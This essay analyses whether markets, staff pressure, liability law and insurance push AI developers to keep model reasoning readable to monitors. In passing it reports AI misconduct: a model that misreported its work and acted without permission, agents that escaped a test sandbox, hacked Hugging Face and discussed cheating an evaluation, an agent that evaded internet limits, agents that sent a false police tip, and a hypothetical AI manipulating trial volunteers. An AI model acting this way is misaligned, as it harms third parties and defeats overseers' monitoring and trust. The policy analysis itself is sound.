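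Reputation also restrains some developers more than others. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an established company that must meet a stricter safety standard than a newcomer to avoid a scandal. Each company trains a simple statistical model and chooses how much of its data to label for performance and how much for safety. Because the two aims conflict, the established company gives up some performance to meet its standard. A newcomer can then outperform it with a finite amount of data, even if the established company has unlimited data. With settings based on language models, there is a range in which multiplying the established company's data by 16 only multiplies the amount the newcomer needs by eight.

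This is closer to the choice over readable reasoning, because safety requires giving something up. A leading developer that accepts a monitorability tax to protect its reputation may make it easier for a lesser-known developer to compete without accepting one. Jagadeesan and colleagues also find that a newcomer needs more data as its safety standard approaches the established company's. A common standard would therefore stop newcomers from undercutting established companies on safety, but it would also make market entry harder.

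### What business buyers seem to pay for

The most useful evidence would be a survey, with a published sample and method, of how much more businesses would pay for a model whose reasoning an auditor could read. No such survey seems to be public, and there is no clear case of a business paying that premium. Asking buyers whether security or auditability matters wouldn't show what they would pay, since most will say yes when they don't have to spend anything. Buyers may also mean something other than readable reasoning when they talk about auditability. A bank that wants a record of what an AI agent did can get one from logs of its actions, even if nobody can read the agent's reasoning.

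Developers' sales pitches are indirect evidence of what customers reward. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI promoted GPT-6.2 Astra in November by saying that the model's documents follow instructions more closely and "read less like AI", and that it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. These claims indicate what OpenAI thinks its customers want, though they aren't reliable evidence about the model. OpenAI also published the model's weaker monitoring results and evidently didn't expect them to ruin the launch.

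Investors apparently expect businesses to pay for information about how well AI models perform. Vals AI, a for-profit company that measures performance on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced a $40 million funding round, according to CNBC. METR, which assesses dangerous capabilities and behaviour, by contrast depends on donors. A government agency might have stronger reasons than businesses to pay for oversight, and more power to demand it.

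### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Customers' interest in reliable behaviour may have helped to stop the release of one model. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but cancelled in late September after internal tests. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete, but worse at reporting what it had done. It could also carry on without asking the user for permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe.

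Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that with safety and alignment "there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). A model that pushes through obstacles finishes more work, but some obstacles are limits that the user wants it to respect. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the original report didn't identify the evaluations, so outsiders can't judge how bad the results were.

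OpenAI had a commercial reason to cancel its next model, since few businesses want an assistant that misreports its work. It also faced political and legal pressure. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* mentions a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents that same week and a lawsuit that Florida's attorney general had filed in June. The company had just halted training of its most powerful models after an agent got around its internet restrictions, though it called that a separate case. Sam Altman had also recently endorsed calls for a slower pace, so releasing a model with known alignment problems would have looked hypocritical. Any of these motives could explain the decision, or the people who ran the tests may have thought the model wasn't safe enough.

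The cancellation probably hurt OpenAI less than the loss of a flagship model might suggest. The company hoped to reuse the underlying base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after the planned October launch.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though monitorability had fallen substantially, and GPT-6.2 Astra even though it had fallen further in some tests. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. Three decisions by one company can't prove much, but they are what one would expect if developers respond more strongly to faults that users can notice.

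### Investors

Investors can ask for information that ordinary customers never see. In the United States, a company that sells shares to the public must describe its material risks, and shareholders can sue if the description misled them. A developer that relies on reading its models' reasoning might have to warn investors that this method is becoming less effective. But a general warning about AI safety could be enough to comply, and disclosing a risk doesn't oblige the developer to reduce it.

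Both leading developers have reason to care about investors' opinions. Bloomberg reported in November that Anthropic's stock-market debut was days away, while OpenAI had postponed its listing until the following year and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. An accident just before a share sale would be expensive, so developers have some reason to avoid reckless releases. But slow growth would also hurt the share price. There is no public sign that any investor has required a readable design as a condition of funding.

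Investors have limited reason to insist on systems that are easier to align. However much damage a model does to other people, shareholders can lose only the value of their shares. If a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer, one twice as bad would cost them nothing extra. A pension fund that owns shares across the whole economy would also lose from damage to other companies, so it has more reason to press for caution.

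### Employees

Some employees know things that customers and investors can't find out, such as how a model's architecture works. They can argue against a design, refuse to work on it or leave. When OpenAI's board tried to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. The attempt failed. Employees can clearly influence a developer, but in this case most supported the chief executive against a board that had lost confidence in him.

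Employees who resign can warn the public, but they no longer take part in decisions about the next model. By May 2024, eight people known for their concerns about safety had recently left OpenAI, two of them reportedly dismissed for alleged leaks. Jan Leike, who had led work on controlling highly capable AI, complained that his team struggled to get computing power although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. Speaking out may also cost former employees money. Daniel Kokotajlo said he gave up equity to remain free to criticise the company.

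A larger group of employees signed the July 2026 open letter on pacing AI development. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed it, and guessed that this was 8 to 10% of all staff at frontier developers. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes her describing the letter as a request for the US government to pace development. Staff pressure, including an Anthropic researcher's resignation with a public warning, may have influenced Amodei's and Altman's calls for slower development in September. But the letter didn't ask for readable designs.

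At OpenAI, Mikita Balesni tried to influence model architecture directly. Hindustan Times recounts that during the summer some AI company staff discussed efforts to build more opaque models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid this, and Balesni posted it in an internal channel that included Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and colleagues had written their own version, which asked companies to agree not to pursue designs that prevent people from seeing a model's working. He discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. OpenAI reportedly limited Astra's looping, and arguments like his may have contributed, but no public account establishes that they did.

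OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Wang around the start of October. The company had begun investigating a leak after The Information reported on Astra's design. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the three researchers deny sharing any outside the company.

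The researchers say OpenAI gave them different explanations for firing them, none in writing. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, although he was the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says he believes the real reason was his repeated warnings about the loss of monitorability. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. She says it had given her that access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked.

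OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it didn't dismiss them for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced by Financial Express, the company refers to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described in their open letter. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself. That is hard to reconcile with the reason Wang says she was given.

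Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated against its critics would have strong reasons to deny it. An employee who had leaked secrets would have similar reasons to deny the leak. Developers also need to protect their designs from competitors. Or the researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly against people who hadn't challenged its plans.

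In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI and other developers not to make changes that further reduce monitorability while developers still depend on it for safety. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they also feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI replied that it encourages such debate and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It later said it had run a pilot with embedded researchers from METR and Redwood Research, though METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share.

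Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations. He has an interest in the dispute, but if he is right, this fear affects more than OpenAI's internal debates. It would also weaken the employee interviews that Redwood Research's proposed depth checks partly rely on. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors, which would protect employees who cooperate and help companies keep genuine trade secrets.

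## Liability for harm

People harmed by an AI system are often not its customers, so they can't put pressure on the developer by taking their business elsewhere. They can sue, though, and a developer that expects to pay for accidents has more reason to prevent them. In the worked example, the developer bore 10% of accident losses and would have had to bear 80% for the readable design to pay for itself. How far liability raises the developer's share of losses depends on the legal rule, what injured people can prove and how much the developer can afford to pay.

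### Negligence, strict liability and design defects

*Negligence* is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a formula. A defendant who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of the accident and $L$ is the loss it would cause. Most precautions only make an accident less likely, so for them $P$ should be the reduction in probability. The readable design costs $200 million a year and lowers the chance of a $50 billion accident by 0.5 percentage points, which avoids $250 million in expected losses. A careful firm would choose it, and one that chose the opaque design to save money would be negligent. But if it avoided only $150 million, the opaque design would be the reasonable choice.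 A court would need to know how much the readable design reduces the risk, and nobody has measured that for a frontier model.

Under *strict liability*, the developer pays for harm whether or not it took reasonable care. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody understands the same way. A court would then not need to judge the architecture. The developer would compare the designs itself, using information that no court has, and would expect to pay $750 million a year with the opaque design and $500 million with the readable one.

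A *design defect* is a fault in a product's design, rather than a mistake in making one copy of it. Lawyers often class claims over such defects as strict liability, but Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential 1998 guide for US judges, moved them closer to negligence. Under the Restatement, courts weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, and the claimant usually has to point to a safer design that was feasible. For an opaque model, the safer design could be an ordinary transformer that reasons in text. The law in California, where several frontier developers are based, favors claimants more. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant there who shows that a design caused an injury can require the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

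### What a claimant would have to prove

Courts may not consider a model's architecture when they assess liability. Weil points out that after a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, a court might ask whether a developer ran the usual tests and ignore the developer's decision to build an opaque model. A design defect claim is more promising because it challenges the design itself.

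The developer could reply that its competitors build models the same way. Custom is evidence of reasonable care, but it doesn't settle the question. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. A receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. Similarly, a court could find developers careless even if they all looped their models heavily. Kierans and colleagues also argue that voluntary standards can carry legal weight, so a claimant might cite the Frontier Model Forum's stated preference for designs that need written reasoning.

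Causation is a bigger obstacle. In the example, the yearly risk is 1.5% with the opaque design and 1% with the readable one, which would therefore prevent only one accident in three. Civil courts generally require claimants to show that their account is more likely than not. A claimant with only these figures would lose every time, because any given accident would probably have happened with the readable design too. To win, the claimant would need evidence about the particular accident, for instance that the model had planned it over many steps that a monitor could have read, but an opaque model doesn't leave that evidence.

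The claimant may not know that the design was opaque. Outsiders still don't know how much Astra loops, for example. A US court can order a developer to hand over documents, but usually only after the claimant has alleged enough facts to avoid dismissal, and a lawyer has to decide whether the case is worth taking before seeing any of the documents.

The claimant might also have no comparable alternative to point to. If a developer looped a model twice, the claimant could cite an ordinary transformer with similar abilities. But if a latent-reasoning model far outperformed every model that reasoned in text, the developer could argue that the proposed alternative was a different and much worse product.

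Finally, a negligent defendant generally pays only for harm of a kind it could have foreseen. A developer might argue that nobody could have predicted its model's behaviour. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that courts should not accept this defence merely because the path to the harm was new or obscure. That seems right when the developer chose to make its system opaque, since developers could otherwise gain a defence by making their systems harder to understand. But a developer that took all reasonable precautions may not be negligent, even if the injury was foreseeable. According to Huq, in *When Autonomous AI Breaks the Law*, the Law Commission of England and Wales gives the example of a robot that injures a child despite such precautions.

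Some scholars want courts to look at design more directly, though their proposals are not law. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes using an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of whether its makers took enough care. *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes a proposal by communication professor Martin Hilbert to count architecture among the human choices that someone should be held responsible for.

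### When the developer can't pay

A company can't pay more than it has. Suppose the developer in the example could pay at most $20 billion before going bankrupt. Strict liability would then cost it an expected $300 million a year with the opaque design and $200 million with the readable one. The readable design would save it $100 million in damages but cost $200 million to run, so the developer would still choose the opaque design.

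Negligence can work better in this situation because a developer that takes enough care pays nothing. But that advantage depends on how courts treat causation.

| Rule | Expected yearly payment, opaque design | Expected yearly payment, readable design | Design the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, unlimited funds | $750m | $500m | Readable |
| Strict liability, at most $20bn | $300m | $200m | Opaque |
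| Negligence, at most $20bn, with payment for every accident | $300m | $0 | Readable |
| Negligence, at most $20bn, with payment only for accidents that the readable design would have prevented | $100m | $0 | Opaque |

The table assumes that claimants always win when the rule entitles them to, which makes every rule look more effective than it would be. On the other hand, a developer worth more than a trillion dollars could probably pay more than $20 billion. But a large accident would reduce the developer's value just when it needed the money, and even a developer of that size could not pay for all the harm from an accident that cost trillions.

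### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay more for moderate accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and, when few people volunteer, manipulates some into taking part. The harm is limited, but a more calculating system might have behaved well until it had a chance to do something far worse. Weil would have the court add punitive damages to the victims' compensation, to charge the developer for the risk of a disaster too large for anyone to insure.

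Suppose ten near misses happen for every $50 billion accident. The developer can pay only $20 billion, so $30 billion goes uncompensated. If courts add a tenth of the shortfall, or $3 billion, to the damages for each near miss, the opaque design costs an expected $450 million a year in punitive damages and $300 million a year for the large accidents. The total is $750 million, the same amount a developer with unlimited funds would expect to pay. The readable design costs $500 million on the same basis, so the developer would again expect to save $250 million a year by choosing it.

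The method fails if near misses are rare. Weil calculates that punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times that loss if there were ten. If near misses turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring developers to get approval before release, as drug companies must.

Courts would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that never happened. American law also limits punitive damages, which usually require malice or recklessness. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish harm to people outside the case. Weil's award might survive the *Philip Morris* ruling because it would charge for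 a risk, not for past injuries to other people, but a developer would certainly appeal.

The proposal could also favour opaque designs. To win punitive damages, the victims in Weil's drug trial would have to show that the system had deceived them deliberately, and the best evidence of that would be its written reasoning.

Weil notes that even developers who expect to pay for all the harm they cause will do too little safety research, because it is a public good. If one developer found a cheaper way to keep models readable, the others would benefit too, but no court would reward the developer for the discovery.

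### Does liability reward opacity?

If a model's chain of thought includes "Let's hack", it can help engineers prevent an accident, but a claimant's lawyers can also use it as evidence after one. Galetti (2026), in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, suspects that this makes opacity attractive, because a company doesn't have to disclose what it doesn't know. He suggests that this might help explain Astra's design. He says this is partly speculation, and OpenAI's reported limit on looping is some evidence against it, but the incentive he describes could still be real.

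A readable design makes accidents less likely but may make it easier for claimants to win. The table shows the worked example under strict liability, assuming the developer has unlimited funds and using invented figures for claimants' chances of winning.

| Claimants' chance of winning | Expected payment, opaque | Expected payment, readable | Effect of choosing the readable design |
|---|---|---|---|
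| 80% against either design | $600m | $400m | saves $200m |
| 40% against opaque, 80% against readable | $300m | $400m | adds $100m |
| 90% against opaque, 80% against readable | $675m | $400m | saves $275m |

If readable reasoning doubles claimants' chance of winning, liability makes the readable design less attractive than it would be without liability, because the developer pays $100 million more in damages on top of the $200 million monitorability tax. In this example, the readable design reduces damages only if claimants are less than 1.5 times as likely to win against it as against the less readable design.

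The problem is smaller than it looks, partly because even an opaque model leaves records of what it did, such as commands and network traffic, which may be enough to prove that it caused the harm. Readable reasoning can also help the developer, by showing that the developer's monitors worked or that a user deceived the model. Kierans and colleagues cite research on the nuclear industry, including work with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that a company can significantly reduce its liability by keeping thorough records of how it manages risk.

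A developer worried that its records could be used against it can also monitor its model's reasoning during use and then delete the reasoning, which is cheaper than redesigning the model. LaRoche (2026) observes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that US state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep. Ordinary court rules fill part of this gap. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant records, and if it deliberately destroys electronic ones, a judge may tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable.

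But those rules cover only records that exist, so they don't reach a company whose model never wrote down its reasoning. A duty to keep chains of thought could therefore make opaque designs more attractive, because developers of readable ones would lose the option of deleting those records. Lawmakers could avoid this by combining the duty with a presumption against a developer whose product nobody can examine. As the last row of the table shows, a presumption that raised claimants' chance of winning against the opaque design to 90% would make the readable design worth its cost for a developer that could pay damages in full. If the developer could pay only $20 billion, the saving would shrink to $110 million and it would still choose the opaque design.

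*Suspicious Minds* (Winter and O'Keefe, 2026) argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that advances in capability can't come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise a system. The article opens with the year's incidents, including one in which Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. In a case like that, an investigator can easily trace the tip but will find it harder to establish whether the agent was trying to deceive anyone, and may have to guess if they can't read its reasoning.

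A presumption of defect can influence design only if it affects some designs more than others. All large neural networks are hard to explain, so a court might presume a defect in readable and opaque models alike. Developers of readable models would then have an advantage only because they could use the written reasoning to rebut the presumption. That advantage would shrink if people trusted written reasoning less, and the recent decline in monitorability gives them reason to.

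### European law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive includes a presumption of this kind. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or the developer's servers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came out before that date, so they fall under rules from 1985 unless OpenAI changes them enough to make them new products.

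Liability under the directive doesn't depend on fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so claimants don't have to propose a better architecture. They get help with evidence in three stages:

1. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting its trade secrets.
2. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
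3. If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that they are likely.

The directive's introductory text cites having to explain an AI system's inner workings as an example of such difficulty. A developer can rebut the presumptions, which should be easier if it can show the court the system's reasoning in readable form. This rule is the closest current law comes to making a developer pay for opacity, though legislators wrote it for complex products in general and courts haven't yet applied it to a frontier model.

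Under the directive, only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data. Property and data used exclusively for work are excluded. In most cases, a developer can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers will find it hard to use this defence for a loss of monitorability, because their own researchers have published warnings about it since 2025.

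Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a state is late, people there generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. Claimants may therefore get the new presumptions later in some countries than in others.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue for negligence by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a developer's fault had caused the system's harmful output. Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned the proposal in early 2025. A company harmed by another company's AI therefore still has to rely mainly on national law.

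### American law

In the United States, most claims against AI developers rest on state law. Two federal bills would change this. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products and let injured people sue under federal law. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), that act could make companies that build or run AI agents civilly and criminally liable when the agents hack something. It was still a bill in November. The law firm also points to a major AI provider whose contracts make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term shifts losses to the customer, but it doesn't bind other people the system harms.

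The lawsuits that have progressed furthest concern chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed a chatbot company for her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, and treated the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that the judge later refused to let the defendants appeal immediately. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

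Twelve similar cases against OpenAI are now before a single California court. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the claimants say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. In another case, Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges design defect under both strict liability and negligence, so the claim can proceed under one theory if the court rejects the other. No court seems to have ruled after a trial that a frontier model's design was defective.

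These cases could affect how developers train their models, for instance by giving them a reason to make chatbots less agreeable. But they concern behaviour that users could see, and none seems to depend on whether anyone could have monitored the model's reasoning.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how these rules might apply when the victim is a third party. During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, several hundred of the company's agents broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. According to an independent review described in California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026), the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages about how to cheat in the evaluation.

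| Who might sue OpenAI | Possible ground | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Unauthorised access to its computers, or negligence | It indicated that it wouldn't take legal action |
| Hugging Face's users | Negligence | Courts rarely compensate strangers for purely financial losses |
| A safety nonprofit | Unfair competition, based on California's anti-hacking law | It has to show that the attack cost it something |
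| The state of California | Unsafe practices and misleading statements | It has to prove that OpenAI's safeguards fell short of what the law required |

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued on 29 September. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided that "somebody" had to sue after Hugging Face declined to and Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face. LASST says that, as far as it knows, no AI has hacked it. This could defeat the case, because since 2004 California's unfair competition law has allowed private parties to sue only if they have lost money or property.

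The suit also tests a new Californian rule. Since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system can't defend itself there by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm," according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court took a similar view in June, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Defendants in California can still dispute causation and foreseeability. The rule also refers to harm to the plaintiff, which may be a problem for LASST. And because the anti-hacking law covers *knowing* access, LASST has to show that OpenAI knew what the agents were doing, even if the agents themselves knew.

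California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, doesn't face the same standing problem. He sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", as Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports. Bonta called the Hugging Face hack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI says it has worked openly to understand and fix the problem, and that the suit singles it out for something every major lab has found. It calls LASST's suit "completely without merit".

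The models' written reasoning helped investigators work out what the agents had been trying to do. Galetti says this reasoning also forced OpenAI to admit its models were responsible, but published accounts of the inquiry don't establish this. Hugging Face had already discovered the attack, and the agents' commands and messages would have left traces even if their reasoning had been opaque.

In court, the reasoning could help either side. OpenAI could use it to argue that the agents were trying to cheat on a test and that no employee had told them to attack anyone. The state could use it to argue that a monitor reading the reasoning at the time would have seen the attack coming. The second argument works only against a developer whose models have readable reasoning, since a developer can't be careless for failing to read reasoning that doesn't exist. A court would close this loophole if it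 treated choosing an opaque design as careless in itself, but that claim doesn't appear to be in either suit.

The remedies also have little to do with architecture. LASST wants an injunction to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI could comply by building a more secure test environment around the same model. *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in a separate suit, nonprofits asked a California court on 12 November to freeze the development of advanced AI at five companies. Such an order would stop the development of both readable and opaque models.

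The new European directive wouldn't help Hugging Face, because companies can't claim under it. It might not help individual users either, because it covers products that a company has put on the market or into service, and OpenAI says the attack came mainly from a research model that it used only internally. This gap is serious because developers often try new architectures in internal models first.

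### Evidence that liability changes designs

No published study seems to show that liability has changed the design of a frontier model. The clearest responses to lawsuits so far are safeguards that changed who could use chatbots and how, without changing the architecture. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued it, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats that November.

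Software companies sometimes remove a feature after a lawsuit. Snapchat had a filter that displayed how fast a user was moving, and parents sued after young men died in a car crash at more than 100 miles an hour. In May 2021 a federal appeals court let the case proceed, and the next month NPR reported that Snap was removing the filter. Snap said few people used it, so the company gave up very little, whereas an AI developer would lose much more by abandoning a better-performing architecture.

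Research on other industries gives mixed results. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) studied American manufacturers and found that product liability raised research and development spending relative to sales by 15% at average liability costs, but reduced it at very high costs. This suggests that moderate liability can encourage companies to redesign their products, though not all of the spending they measured was on safety.

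Liability can also change how carefully customers behave. A 1994 US law ended most manufacturers' liability for small aircraft once they were 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) found that an aircraft's probability of an accident fell by about 14% when it passed that age, apparently because pilots and owners took more care once they could no longer sue the manufacturer. The finding is less relevant to bystanders like Hugging Face, which have no control over how a developer tests its agents.

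The evidence is less encouraging for catastrophic risks. Hyperdimensional argues that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent extreme accidents, because managers tend to ignore such large losses. Companies may also arrange to have less to lose in a lawsuit. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) estimated that attempts to avoid liability for long-term hazards, such as exposure to carcinogens, increased the number of small corporations in the United States by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980. Training a frontier model takes too much computing for a small company to do alone, but a large developer could let a thinly funded partner run its riskiest systems. Unless a court still held the developer responsible, injured people would then have to seek compensation from a company that couldn't pay.

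## Insurance, and legal protection in exchange for certification

A developer that can't pay for the largest accidents it might cause has too little to fear from lawsuits. Lawmakers could make it buy insurance, so that it pays for the risk in advance and the insurer has money at stake in how it builds its models. They could also protect it from some lawsuits if it meets a safety standard. Either approach could reward a readable design, but only if the premium or the certificate depends on how readable the design is.

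### How an insurer can act as a regulator

An insurer can refuse to cover risky customers or charge them more. It can also make customers pay the first part of any loss, require precautions and inspect their premises. After an accident, it can refuse to pay a customer who broke the policy's terms. Insurers have also set technical standards. They founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, as Trout, Koyejo and colleagues note in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026).

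But people tend to take less care when someone else will pay for their accidents, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers' precautions outweigh this effect, so that insurance reduces harm overall. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has a commercial interest in the answer, though the company didn't fund the paper.

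Insurance can only help if something is already making companies careless. Trout finds several such pressures on frontier developers: they may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, they are racing for market share, and their founders tend to be overconfident. Insurers can do most about catastrophes that harm people who aren't customers, because companies already lose business when their products are faulty. Readable reasoning is also most useful for preventing this kind of accident.

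Whether insurers reduce harm depends on the type of customer, risk and insurer, and on how insurers compete. Critics cite insurers that underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

### How large a discount would have to be

The developer in the worked example needs another $175 million a year before it will choose the readable design. Suppose an insurer knows the true risks, charges exactly what it expects to pay out, and covers the $5 billion that each accident would cost the developer. The premium is then $75 million with the opaque design and $50 million with the readable one. This $25 million discount only replaces the $25 million that the developer would have saved on accidents without insurance, so ordinary liability insurance adds nothing to the incentive, even when it is priced perfectly.

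A law could require more cover than that. The table assumes that the developer pays its premium and nothing else.

| Required cover for each accident | Premium, opaque design | Premium, readable design | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3bn | $4.5m | $3m | $1.5m |
| $5bn | $75m | $50m | $25m |
| $16bn | $240m | $160m | $80m |
| $40bn | $600m | $400m | $200m |

The discount offsets the $200 million monitorability tax only when the developer has to insure at least $40 billion per accident. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Trout and colleagues think that by 2030 insurers could offer billions in cover to businesses that use AI agents, if the industry cooperates.

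An insurer could have more influence by refusing to cover opaque models. If developers couldn't legally operate without insurance, a refusal would threaten their whole business. But a competing insurer might cover the same model on easier terms. This is one reason Trout wants lawmakers to encourage a single specialised insurer that would cover only catastrophic risks for the few largest developers. Ideally, it would be a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, so it would want them to be careful.

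Trout would also stop developers from using *pure captives*, insurers that cover only the company that owns them, because no outsider would have money at stake. A mutual's members, however, could agree to relax the rule if they all wanted to loop their models more, and people outside the mutual would bear any losses above the insured amount.

### Why frontier AI is hard to insure

Insurers usually learn what a precaution is worth by comparing claims from customers who take it with claims from those who don't. In the worked example, they would have to distinguish a yearly accident risk of 1.5% from one of 1%. By the usual statistical conventions (95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference), that would take about 7,800 years of experience with each design. Ten developers, five using each design, would need more than 1,500 years to accumulate that much experience.

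Past claims also go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. They propose using performance test results instead of claims data. This should work for common mistakes such as wrong refunds, but it is less convincing for rare and dangerous behaviour, because frontier models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them. An insurer might therefore value a readable chain of thought as evidence that doesn't depend only on how the model behaved.

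Losses may also come all at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 million. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of paying more than $200 million in a year is below 0.2%. If all the businesses rely on one model and fail together, the expected payment is the same, but the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so a real insurer could face something close to the second case.

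They therefore advise insurers to exclude risks of this kind that can't yet be insured, such as losses from a failure at the company that supplies the model. This protects the insurer, but it also excludes from coverage the losses that depend most on the model's architecture. A travel agency's premium would then reflect how carefully the agency uses its chatbot and would give the developer no reason to build a readable model.

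The insurer also has to find out what it is insuring, but most of its customers can't say how many times their supplier's model loops. A frontier developer could tell its own insurer in confidence, but it would have to trust that insurer with a secret its competitors want, and if the insurer were a mutual, those competitors would own it.

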